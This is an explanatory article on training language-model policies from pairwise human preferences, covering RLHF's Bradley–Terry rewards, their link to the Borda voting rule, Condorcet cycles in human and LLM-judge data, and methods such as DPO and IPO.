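# Training AI policies from preferences without a scalar reward, and what social choice theory contributes

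## What does it mean to train a policy without a scalar reward?

A language model receives a text prompt and produces a text answer. It picks each word at random according to probabilities it computes, so one prompt can lead to many answers. Researchers therefore describe the model as a policy π, a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible answers y. Training the policy changes these probabilities.

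The first and longest round of training teaches a model only to continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), such a model completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers correct this with further training, called post-training, which today has three main parts: imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result. Preferences matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or the right balance between two considerations.

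Developers learn about those qualities from annotators, people or models standing in for them, who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. As the number of annotators grows, the share who pick y over y′ approaches the win rate P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′.

The usual method converts these win rates into a scalar reward, a single number per answer meant to measure how good the answer is for everyone, and then trains the policy to score well. Training without a scalar reward instead uses a preference model that takes two answers and predicts the win rate between them. The policy learns to produce answers that win against those of rival policies. The two approaches can lead to different results when annotators disagree.

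### How RLHF turns comparisons into a policy

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An early version appeared in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where a person watched pairs of short clips of a computer agent's behaviour and chose the better one, and the software fitted a reward to the choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 and a broad range of written instructions. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstration answers to about 13,000 prompts. They had hired 40 contractors, who then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the policy against that reward on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. Annotators preferred the answers of the resulting model,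 which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had absorbed mostly the preferences of their contractors and researchers, rather than any broader set of human values.

Once the model can follow instructions, two stages remain. The first fits the reward, and it nearly always relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a score r(x, y) exists for every answer and that

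P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that about 73% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Only gaps count, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Given a set of comparisons in which an annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻ on prompt x, the developer looks for the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

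L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])).

The loss is a sum over all recorded comparisons. A comparison adds little to the loss if the preferred answer already scores far higher than the rejected one, and a lot if it scores far lower. When annotators rank several answers at once, developers usually split the ranking into pairs and use the same loss.

In the second stage the policy trains on the fitted reward. It maximises

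E[r(x, y)] − τ · E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))].

The first term is the average reward over prompts x and over answers y that the policy itself produces. The second is the KL penalty. Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood after imitation training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The weight τ sets the price of moving away. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. If optimisation runs to its ideal end, the result has a closed form:

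π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ).

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that rises with its reward. The policy barely changes when τ is large, but when τ is small, an answer with even a slightly higher reward than the others gets almost all the probability.

### Eleven annotators and three answers

Suppose eleven annotators rank three answers, A, B and C, to one prompt. Five rank them A, B, C from best to worst, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. A's win rate against B is 8/11, because the first and third groups rank A higher. B's win rate against C is also 8/11, from the first and second groups, and C's win rate against A is 6/11, from the second and third.

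| Answer | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average (Borda score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8/11 | 5/11 | 13/22 |
| B | 3/11 | – | 8/11 | 11/22 |
| C | 6/11 | 3/11 | – | 9/22 |

A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it leaves the group without a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. Nobody in the group is confused. Each of the eleven has a perfectly consistent ranking, and the circle appears only when the rankings are put together. (How often real groups produce such circles is an empirical matter.)

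No set of scores can reproduce these win rates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of y against y′ equal e^r(y) / e^r(y′), so the odds of A against B, of B against C and of C against A must multiply to exactly 1. Here the odds are 8/3, 8/3 and 6/5, and their product is about 8.5. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fits if and only if each answer can be assigned a positive number so that the odds between any two answers equal the ratio of their numbers. If the data break this condition, fitting still returns the scores of the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, as measured by KL divergence between true and predicted win rates. More data do not close the remaining gap between the two. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win rates were off by an average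 of 6.6 percentage points for data that violated the model, against 2.8 points for data that obeyed it.

### Why a fitted reward follows the Borda rule

The fitted scores in a case like this one are related to a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda introduced in the eighteenth century. In the rule's usual form, a voter who ranks three candidates gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last. The eleven annotators would give A 13 points, B 11 and C 9. Each answer is compared with two rivals by eleven annotators, so dividing its points by 22 gives its average in the table (13/22, 11/22 and 9/22). Ranking answers by average win rate always gives the same order as ranking them by total points, and *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* contains the conversion between points and pairwise margins.

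The Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers in this order too, and the proof is short. Fix one prompt. Suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often, and so many times that the observed shares equal the win rates. Let each answer have a score of its own, free of all the others. Since log(1 + exp(−t)) = −log σ(t), the loss becomes, up to a constant factor,

L(r) = −Σ P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

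where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers. Differentiating with respect to the score of one answer y gives

∂L/∂r(y) = Σ_z [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)],

with z running over the rivals of y. At the minimum this derivative is zero for every answer, so

Σ_z P(y ≻ z) = Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y times the number of rivals. If we add ½ to both sides, we can write the ½ on the right as σ(r(y) − r(y)), so the sum there covers all answers, including y, and equals f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ_z σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for every answer and strictly increasing, so one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted reward.

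For the eleven annotators, solving the equations gives r(A) ≈ 0.25, r(B) = 0 and r(C) ≈ −0.25. The fitted model predicts that 56% prefer A to B, but 73% do. It also predicts that 62% prefer A to C, but only 45% do. The model gets the majority between A and C backwards because scalar rewards put A, B and C in a single order, while the majority preferences form a cycle.

The second stage enlarges this small lead. If the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability, the trained policy gives A 42% with τ = 1, 92% with τ = 0.1, and more than 99% with τ = 0.05. RLHF with a weak KL penalty therefore almost always gives A, even though six of the eleven annotators prefer C to A.

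*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the result to Ernst Zermelo, who derived the key equation in 1929 while working out how to score tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, and Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the win rates came from such a model. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) drops that assumption and gives the statement closest to the one above. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restates it for RLHF and credits Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014.

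Siththaranjan and colleagues also explained what the result implies when annotators differ in ways that are not included in the reward model's inputs. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families, so their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Poorer students then lose information that may decide whether they can afford to study, in exchange for a little convenience for the majority. Borda scores measure how often annotators prefer one answer to another, but do not directly measure how much is at stake for each annotator.

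The proof assumes conditions that real training only partly meets. One is that the best scores are finite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* covers data where they are not. If one answer wins every comparison, for example, the loss keeps falling as its score rises without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues restore a unique solution by adding a small penalty on large scores. A more serious condition is that each answer's score can be set independently of the others. A real reward model computes all scores from shared parameters, which it must do to score answers that no annotator has seen. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. They constructed cases in which every annotator prefers one answer to another but the fitted reward ranks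 the two in the opposite order, which the Borda rule never does. Developers usually train the features as well as the weights, so the linear case is a simplification, but it is enough to show that the equivalence holds only approximately for practical reward models.

### Social choice theory and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's conflicting preferences into one collective decision, as in an election. Ge and colleagues distinguish two traditions. In the first, each vote is a noisy estimate of a common truth, and theorists look for the method that recovers that truth most accurately. Bradley–Terry fitting belongs to this tradition because it treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as error. In the second, people may disagree for good reasons, so theorists specify the properties a fair rule should have, called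 axioms, and work out which rules satisfy them. This axiomatic tradition is the better guide for questions on which annotators hold different values, because there may be no common truth to recover.

The most famous result in social choice theory is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn any collection of individual rankings into one collective ranking, and he set three conditions. The rule must respect unanimity, so that if everyone prefers y to z, so does the group. No single person may dictate the outcome. The rule must also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) defines to mean that if every voter's preference between two candidates is the same in two elections, the two results must agree on that pair. With three or more candidates, no rule meets all three conditions.

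The eleven annotators show how the conflict arises. Majority voting on each pair respects unanimity and independence and has no dictator, but it returns a circle instead of a ranking. The Borda rule always returns a ranking (with ties at worst), but it violates independence. Suppose the five annotators who said A, B, C change their minds only about B and now say A, C, B. No annotator has changed how they rank A against C, but C now has 14 points to A's 13, and a reward fitted to the new comparisons puts C first.

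Arrow's theorem shows that a rule must fail on some collection of rankings, but not how often. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that classical guarantees are typically worst-case in this way and don't account for how preferences are distributed in practice. The theorem also covers only rules that must output a ranking. A policy outputs probabilities, so a method that never builds a ranking falls outside the theorem as Arrow stated it, though it will have trade-offs of its own.

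### Three choices in every method

Halpern and colleagues describe training from human feedback as a pipeline in which developers elicit judgements, aggregate them and optimise a policy. Every method, with or without a reward, involves a choice at each step.

The first choice is what to ask annotators, which includes both the form of the question, such as a pair, a best of three or a full ranking, and the answers that appear in it. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda result for candidates drawn from any distribution, with each win rate weighted by how often the rival appears. Suppose that C appears twice as often as A or B, perhaps because the model that writes the candidates tends to phrase C in two ways. If an answer compared with itself counts as a tie, the scores become 47/88 for A, 49/88 for B and 40/88 for C. B now comes first, although no annotator has changed an opinion, because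 B does well against C and A does not. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which concerns public leaderboards of AI models, proves the same equivalence with Borda when every pair receives the same number of votes, and warns that it may fail when the numbers are unequal.

The developer must also choose how to combine the answers. *Differential Voting* (2026) explains how the training loss determines the voting rule, and constructs losses that correspond to several classical rules. Seemingly minor steps in preparing the data can also change the rule. Many developers replace the split among annotators with the majority's verdict before fitting, because they regard the minority's votes as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks answers by the number of pairwise majority contests they win. In the example each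 answer wins one contest, so the fitted rewards are all equal and RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. Keeping the split would lead to answer A, with the same eleven people and the same loss function.

The last choice is how to optimise the policy. With a scalar reward, the developer sets τ and so decides how far a lead in the scores turns into a lead in probability. Without one, the natural quantity to train on is the win rate between two policies,

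P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′)], with y drawn from π and y′ from π′,

averaged over prompts. Nothing in this expression requires the answers to lie on a single scale, so the circle among A, B and C survives intact. It also means that no single answer is a safe target: a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C, which loses to one that always gives B, which loses to the first. Methods of this family therefore aim at a mixture of answers, most often the maximal lottery, a probability distribution that no other distribution beats on average.

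## How often do group preferences run in a circle?

A scalar reward puts all answers in a single order, so it cannot reproduce majority preferences that form a cycle. How much this matters depends on how often cycles occur among the answers a policy might give. Mathematicians have calculated the chance of a cycle under various assumptions about annotators. Others have looked for cycles in elections, votes on chatbots and language models' judgments.

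### A reward can fail without a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no exact ties, a reward can "capture" majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. A reward captures majority preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher score. This is impossible with a cycle, because each answer in the cycle would have to score higher than itself. If there is no cycle, some answer must beat all the others. Otherwise we could start at any answer, move to one that beats it, and continue until we returned to an answer we had already visited, which would be a cycle. The answer that beats all the others gets the highest score, and repeating this process with the remaining answers gives the other scores.

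This condition concerns only which answer each majority prefers. A Bradley–Terry reward must also match the size of each majority, so the odds around every closed loop of answers must multiply to 1, and the eleven annotators' odds did not. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses the logarithms of these odds, called log-odds, which must add up to zero around each loop.

In one of Xing's examples, with suitable numbers filled in, about 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. These majorities form no cycle, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would reproduce them. But under a Bradley–Terry reward, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A must sum to zero. Here they sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no such reward fits. The closest one ranks B above A, because B's large win over C gives it a Borda score of 64% against A's 60%. Preferences without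 a majority cycle can therefore violate the Bradley–Terry model, and the fitted reward can even rank the wrong answer first. Several of the measurements below detect only violations of Bradley–Terry, not majority cycles.

### What the probability theorems assume

If three annotators each pick one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. The chance grows quickly with the number of answers. We can divide 300 answers into 100 separate groups of three. Because the rankings are random, the groups are independent, so the chance that none contains a cycle is (17/18)^100, about 0.3%.

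Liu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If at least three annotators rank n answers at random, with every ranking equally likely, then

P(at least one Condorcet cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend neither on n nor on the number of annotators. They then extend the bound to the Luce model, in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a positive weight. An annotator draws a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then draws the next from those that remain, and so on down the ranking. The chance of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially as long as the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

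A cycle among many answers may do no harm. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, but the fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. No other policy beats one that always gives the fourth answer, and a fitted reward would also rank that answer first. The more serious case is when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning no answer beats all the others. This always implies a cycle, but as the example shows, a cycle can exist even when there is a Condorcet winner.

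The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls to zero in these models, but much more slowly. Liu and colleagues show that with m annotators and n answers, ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three annotators this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many answers makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. For an even number of annotators it is 1/n. The chance still tends to zero if more than half of the annotators follow the Luce model and the rest have arbitrary rankings.

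These theorems are weaker evidence about real preferences than they appear. In the Luce model, the probability that an annotator ranks y above y′ is the weight of y divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. The population therefore has no cycles (apart from ties), and cycles appear only because a small panel is a noisy sample of it. If one answer has twice the weight of another, two thirds of the population prefer it. Most members of a panel of three would prefer the other answer 26% of the time, but this would happen less than once in a thousand times with a panel of 101. A scalar reward would correctly describe such a population, and fitting one would help remove the cycles caused by sampling.

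Fully random rankings have a similar problem. They split the population evenly on every pair, so any majority in a panel arises by chance. With 1,000 annotators, the typical majority margin is only about three percentage points. Cycles among such near-ties persist as the panel grows, but it matters very little which answer the policy gives.

Liu and colleagues also simulated whole populations instead of panels. They drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, treating all combinations of shares as equally likely, and about 6% of the resulting populations had cyclic preferences. This avoids the sampling problem, but nobody has shown that all combinations are equally likely in real populations. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) points out that any such calculation has to assume a distribution of ballots.

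Two further assumptions are doubtful for text. The Luce model draws each answer's place in the ranking separately, but a language model can phrase the same content in many ways, and an annotator who dislikes one version will probably dislike the others. Limits on the weights also give even the worst answer a fixed chance of beating the best, however many answers there are. That is reasonable for a handful of good answers from a trained policy, but not for everything it could write.

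### Cycles are rare in political elections

According to *BallotRank* (2026), 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) covers 1,171 ranked-ballot elections, most of them for several seats, and finds 13 (about 1%) without a Condorcet winner.

Condorcet winners are less common outside politics. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 73.6% of them had a Condorcet winner. Many of these polls are small (those with a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options), so two options can easily tie, which can prevent a strict winner even without a cycle. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a collection that includes city rankings and sports results. Of these elections, 86% had a strict Condorcet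 winner, and another 8% had a candidate who lost to nobody but tied with someone. In the remaining 6%, every candidate lost to some other candidate, so there must have been a cycle. Among the city rankings, this share was 35%.

One likely reason majority cycles are rare in politics is that voters often place candidates on a common line, such as left to right. If each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction, preferences are single-peaked and majority cycles cannot occur. Preferences over answers to a prompt may also be single-peaked if the answers differ mainly in length or caution. This is less likely if one answer is more accurate, another kinder and a third easier to read.

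Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how such conflicts between criteria can produce cycles. They used a benchmark that tests 23 language models on 57 academic subjects, and treated measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters. In formal logic, two of three measures favoured GPT-4 over Qwen1.5, two favoured Qwen1.5 over GPT-3.5, and two favoured GPT-3.5 over GPT-4. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, partly because they searched many combinations of models and measures. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations, preferences were single-peaked in every subject. Because the voters are measures and not people, the result shows only that cycles are easy to find when criteria conflict.

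### One person can choose in a circle

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each individual's are consistent, as the eleven annotators showed, but individuals can be inconsistent too. In the classic study, *Intransitivity of preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles in which a higher prize came with a lower chance of winning. He expected people to ignore a small difference in the chances and take the higher prize, but to take the safer gamble when the difference was large. Someone who follows this rule can prefer each gamble to the one before it as the prizes rise, yet prefer the first gamble to the last. Tversky observed such cycles, but mainly in participants he had selected because they showed the tendency in a preliminary session, so his experiment does not measure how common it is.

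An annotator could do something similar by choosing the more accurate answer, unless the two are about equally accurate, and then choosing the clearer one. But an observed circle can have other causes. Later work by Rung-Ching Tsai and Ulf Böckenholt models intransitive choices as resulting from random variation that is correlated across comparisons. A person whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next can also appear to choose in circles when a researcher pools the choices. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to ask the same person about the same pairs many times, which developers collecting preference data have little reason to do.

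### Votes on chatbots

The human evidence closest to alignment data comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two language models and vote for the better one. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The log-odds summed around closed loops of models differed from zero by more than sampling noise would explain, so no scalar reward can reproduce the underlying win rates.

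This is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but it does not establish a majority cycle, for the reason given at the start of this section. The sample is also small for establishing one. The 74 pairs are 15% of the 496 possible ones, and they average about 200 votes each, so each win rate has a standard error of around 3.5 percentage points. If 52% of voters truly prefer one model, a sample of that size can easily show a majority for the other. Such close contests are common in the data because, as *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains, the website deliberately concentrated votes on models of similar strength.

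The votes are also counted by model, not by answer. Because users ask different questions, one pair of models may be compared mostly on programming and another mostly on creative writing. A cycle among models can then arise even if annotators have no cyclic preferences among answers to any single prompt.

Xing proposes another explanation, limited attention. Annotators may easily notice an error when they compare an answer with one rival but miss it when they compare the answer with another. In the example with A, B and C, all annotators could agree that A is best and C is worst, but the win rates would still violate the Bradley–Terry model if annotators noticed the difference between B and C much more reliably than the other differences. The apparent conflict between annotators would then be a measurement flaw, and a preference model that fit the win rates exactly would reproduce it.

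Researchers have also deliberately built cyclic data to test preference models that can express cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds its data from answers with separate ratings for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities, changing the criterion from one pair to the next until the comparisons form a circle. The resulting sets of 216 to 363 items are useful for testing what a model can represent, but they don't measure how often annotators' preferences are cyclic.

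### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human annotators with language models, whose preferences can be measured more directly because a model can judge every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test. The answers came from four groups of three models, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested two Llama 3 models as judges on another public dataset, UltraFeedback, and also varied the order. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tested Qwen2.5-Max on AlpacaEval questions with seven answers each.

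| Study | Judge | Unit counted | Share intransitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Groups of three answers | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Groups of three answers | 20.9–22.9% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | Groups of three answers | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Groups of three answers | 10.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Single answers that belong to a cyclic group | 68.0% |

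A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of groups of three. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was not far below that. This supports the suggestion by Xu and colleagues that it could barely tell the answers apart and relied on biases, such as preferring whichever answer came first. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was much lower, and was highest when all three models being compared were of similar quality. Near-ties and order effects therefore account for a good part of these cycles.

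The 68% for Qwen2.5-Max is not comparable with the other rows. When the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers, Yu and colleagues recorded a tie and counted it as a preference in both directions. If A beats B and both tie with C, all three count as a cyclic group, although there is only one clear preference among them. Larger sets of answers also raise the figure. If a coin toss decided each pair among seven answers, all seven would form a single cyclic group 80% of the time.

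Averaging removes most of these cycles. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models across all the instructions, with GPT-4-Turbo judging each pair in both orders, and found no cycle among the models' overall win rates. A few cycles appeared when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair only once, in a random order. This result matters more for leaderboards than for training, where the policy has to choose an answer to each prompt.

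### Several orderings inside one model

If noise alone were the explanation, a model's verdicts should settle into a single ranking with enough repetition. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven openly available models. The models compared 50 jokes, 50 potential victims of a self-driving car, 50 city populations and 50 radioactive half-lives. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

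Chawla and colleagues tested for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A's win rate against C is at least as high as each of the other two. The test also counts violations that are not cycles, such as when A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. Nearly all combinations of model and task had more violations than a single ordering with random noise would produce, and the excess remained when the wording and the order were held fixed. Some of the violations were true cycles. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

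Chawla and colleagues explain this with a mixture. Each time, the model answers according to one of several consistent orderings, and the pooled answers can form a circle, as the votes of a divided group can. They fitted up to five Bradley–Terry orderings per model, and in most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. They also fitted the mixture to human votes on the self-driving car dilemmas. One ordering, which protects children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of the comparisons. Another, which protects doctors and executives, accounted for 26%, and a third for the remaining 15%.

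This explanation has limits, because the number of orderings does not track the number of violations very well. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had a larger excess of violations than gpt-oss-20b, but the fit assigned Gemma one ordering and gpt-oss-20b nearly four. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like extra orderings. And several orderings need not mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B was confused about a fact when it placed Denver third among the 50 cities by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. If a developer uses such a model as an annotator, its cycles may therefore not reflect disagreement among people.

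### The evidence from human annotators is thin

To test this directly, researchers would have many people compare all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt, and repeat this for many prompts. Common datasets do not contain enough data for this. The human labels in AlpacaEval, as Yu and colleagues describe them, cover about 650 questions, with two answers and four annotators per question. A cycle needs at least three answers, and four annotators are too few to estimate a win rate reliably. The test would also be expensive, because narrow majorities take many judgements to confirm. The narrowest majority in the example of the eleven annotators was 6 to 5, and a researcher would need almost 500 judgements of that one pair to distinguish this win rate from an even split at the usual level of confidence.

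There is good evidence that human comparisons violate the Bradley–Terry model and that model judges produce cycles, but so far hardly any that majorities of human annotators produce cycles among answers to a single prompt. Data from political elections suggest that it may be uncommon to have no Condorcet winner, although answers to an open-ended prompt can differ in more ways than candidates for office usually do.

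The case for training without a scalar reward does not depend entirely on cycles. Liu and colleagues describe five annotators who rank three answers from best to worst. Two annotators choose the order y₁, y₂, y₃, and the other three choose y₃, y₁, y₂. There is no cycle, and y₃ is the Condorcet winner. But y₁ has the highest Borda score, so RLHF with a very weak KL penalty would nearly always give y₁, while a policy trained on win rates would give y₃. It is debatable whether that is an improvement, because all five annotators rank y₁ first or second, while two rank y₃ last.

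## Which training methods really do without a reward?

Several common training methods have no separate reward model, but some of them would still give y₁ with the five annotators in the last example, as RLHF does. To sort the methods, we have to check whether what each one maximises amounts to a fixed score for every answer.

### DPO keeps the reward inside the policy

The best-known method without a reward model is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to avoid the cost of RLHF, in which developers train several models and the policy must keep writing new answers during training. They started from the ideal policy that RLHF aims at. With its normalising constant written out, this is

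π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, so it is too expensive to compute. But we can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = τ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ · log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. If we write h(y) for log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) and put the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, we get the DPO loss:

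L(π) = −Σ log σ(τ · h(y⁺) − τ · h(y⁻)).

This is the loss from the first stage of RLHF, with τ · h(y) in place of the reward. Developers can minimise it directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the policy's implied reward ranks the two in the wrong order. The language model is therefore also a reward model, as the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, indicates.

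Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy even when the model doesn't hold, as long as the best-fitting scores are finite. The DPO loss of a policy equals the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward it implies, and every reward corresponds to some policy, so a policy minimizes the DPO loss exactly when its implied reward minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss.

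DPO therefore multiplies an answer's reference probability by a larger factor the higher the answer's Borda score. For the eleven annotators, it gives the same probabilities as RLHF and so favours A.

RLHF and DPO do differ in practice when an answer has won all of its recorded comparisons. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer y to y′, and a developer asks three of them. All three will choose y about half the time (51%). When they do, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is infinite, and DPO pushes the probability of y′ towards zero no matter how large τ is. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less exposed to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which stops its scores from becoming that extreme. DPO lacks this safeguard because it has no separate reward model, but it still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption.

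### IPO maximises the win rate against a fixed opponent

Azar and colleagues also proposed a more general objective. The policy maximises

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] − τ · E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))], with y drawn from π and y′ from μ.

Here μ is a fixed comparison policy, usually the one that wrote the answers in the dataset, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. One choice for Ψ is the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of y against y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, so the objective is the same as RLHF's. The log-odds have no upper limit, which explains the extreme behaviour described above. For example, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

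The simplest choice, the identity function Ψ(q) = q, gives Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The policy maximises its plain win rate against μ, without any Bradley–Terry assumption. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the KL penalty remains effective. If two answers are equally likely and everyone prefers the first, DPO gives the first a probability of 100% for any τ, whereas IPO with τ = 1 gives it 62%.

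But IPO still has one score per answer. Since μ is fixed, every answer y has an average win rate P(y ≻ μ) that does not depend on the policy in training, and the ideal policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ μ) / τ).

This is the RLHF formula with P(y ≻ μ) as the reward. Azar and colleagues point out that a developer could run ordinary RLHF with this reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines IPO this way, with the reference policy as μ.

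IPO avoids having to estimate these averages by minimising a squared error over the recorded comparisons:

L(π) = Σ (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) − 1/(2τ))².

Of the eleven annotators, eight pull h(A) − h(B) towards 1/(2τ) and three pull it towards −1/(2τ), so the average target is 5/(22τ), or about 0.23/τ. The target is also about 0.23/τ for B over C, and about 0.05/τ for C over A. No policy can meet all three targets, because the three differences must add up to zero. The least-squares compromise sets h for each answer to its average win rate divided by τ, plus a shared constant. If μ gives the three answers equal probability and an answer ties with itself, the win rates are 56% for A, 50% for B and 44% for C.

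IPO therefore also ranks A above C, even though the majority prefers C. With a uniform reference policy, IPO gives A 35% of the probability at τ = 1, 54% at τ = 0.1 and more than 99% at τ = 0.01. IPO favours A less strongly than DPO does at the same τ, but ranks the answers in the same order. If C makes up half of μ, both methods rank B first.

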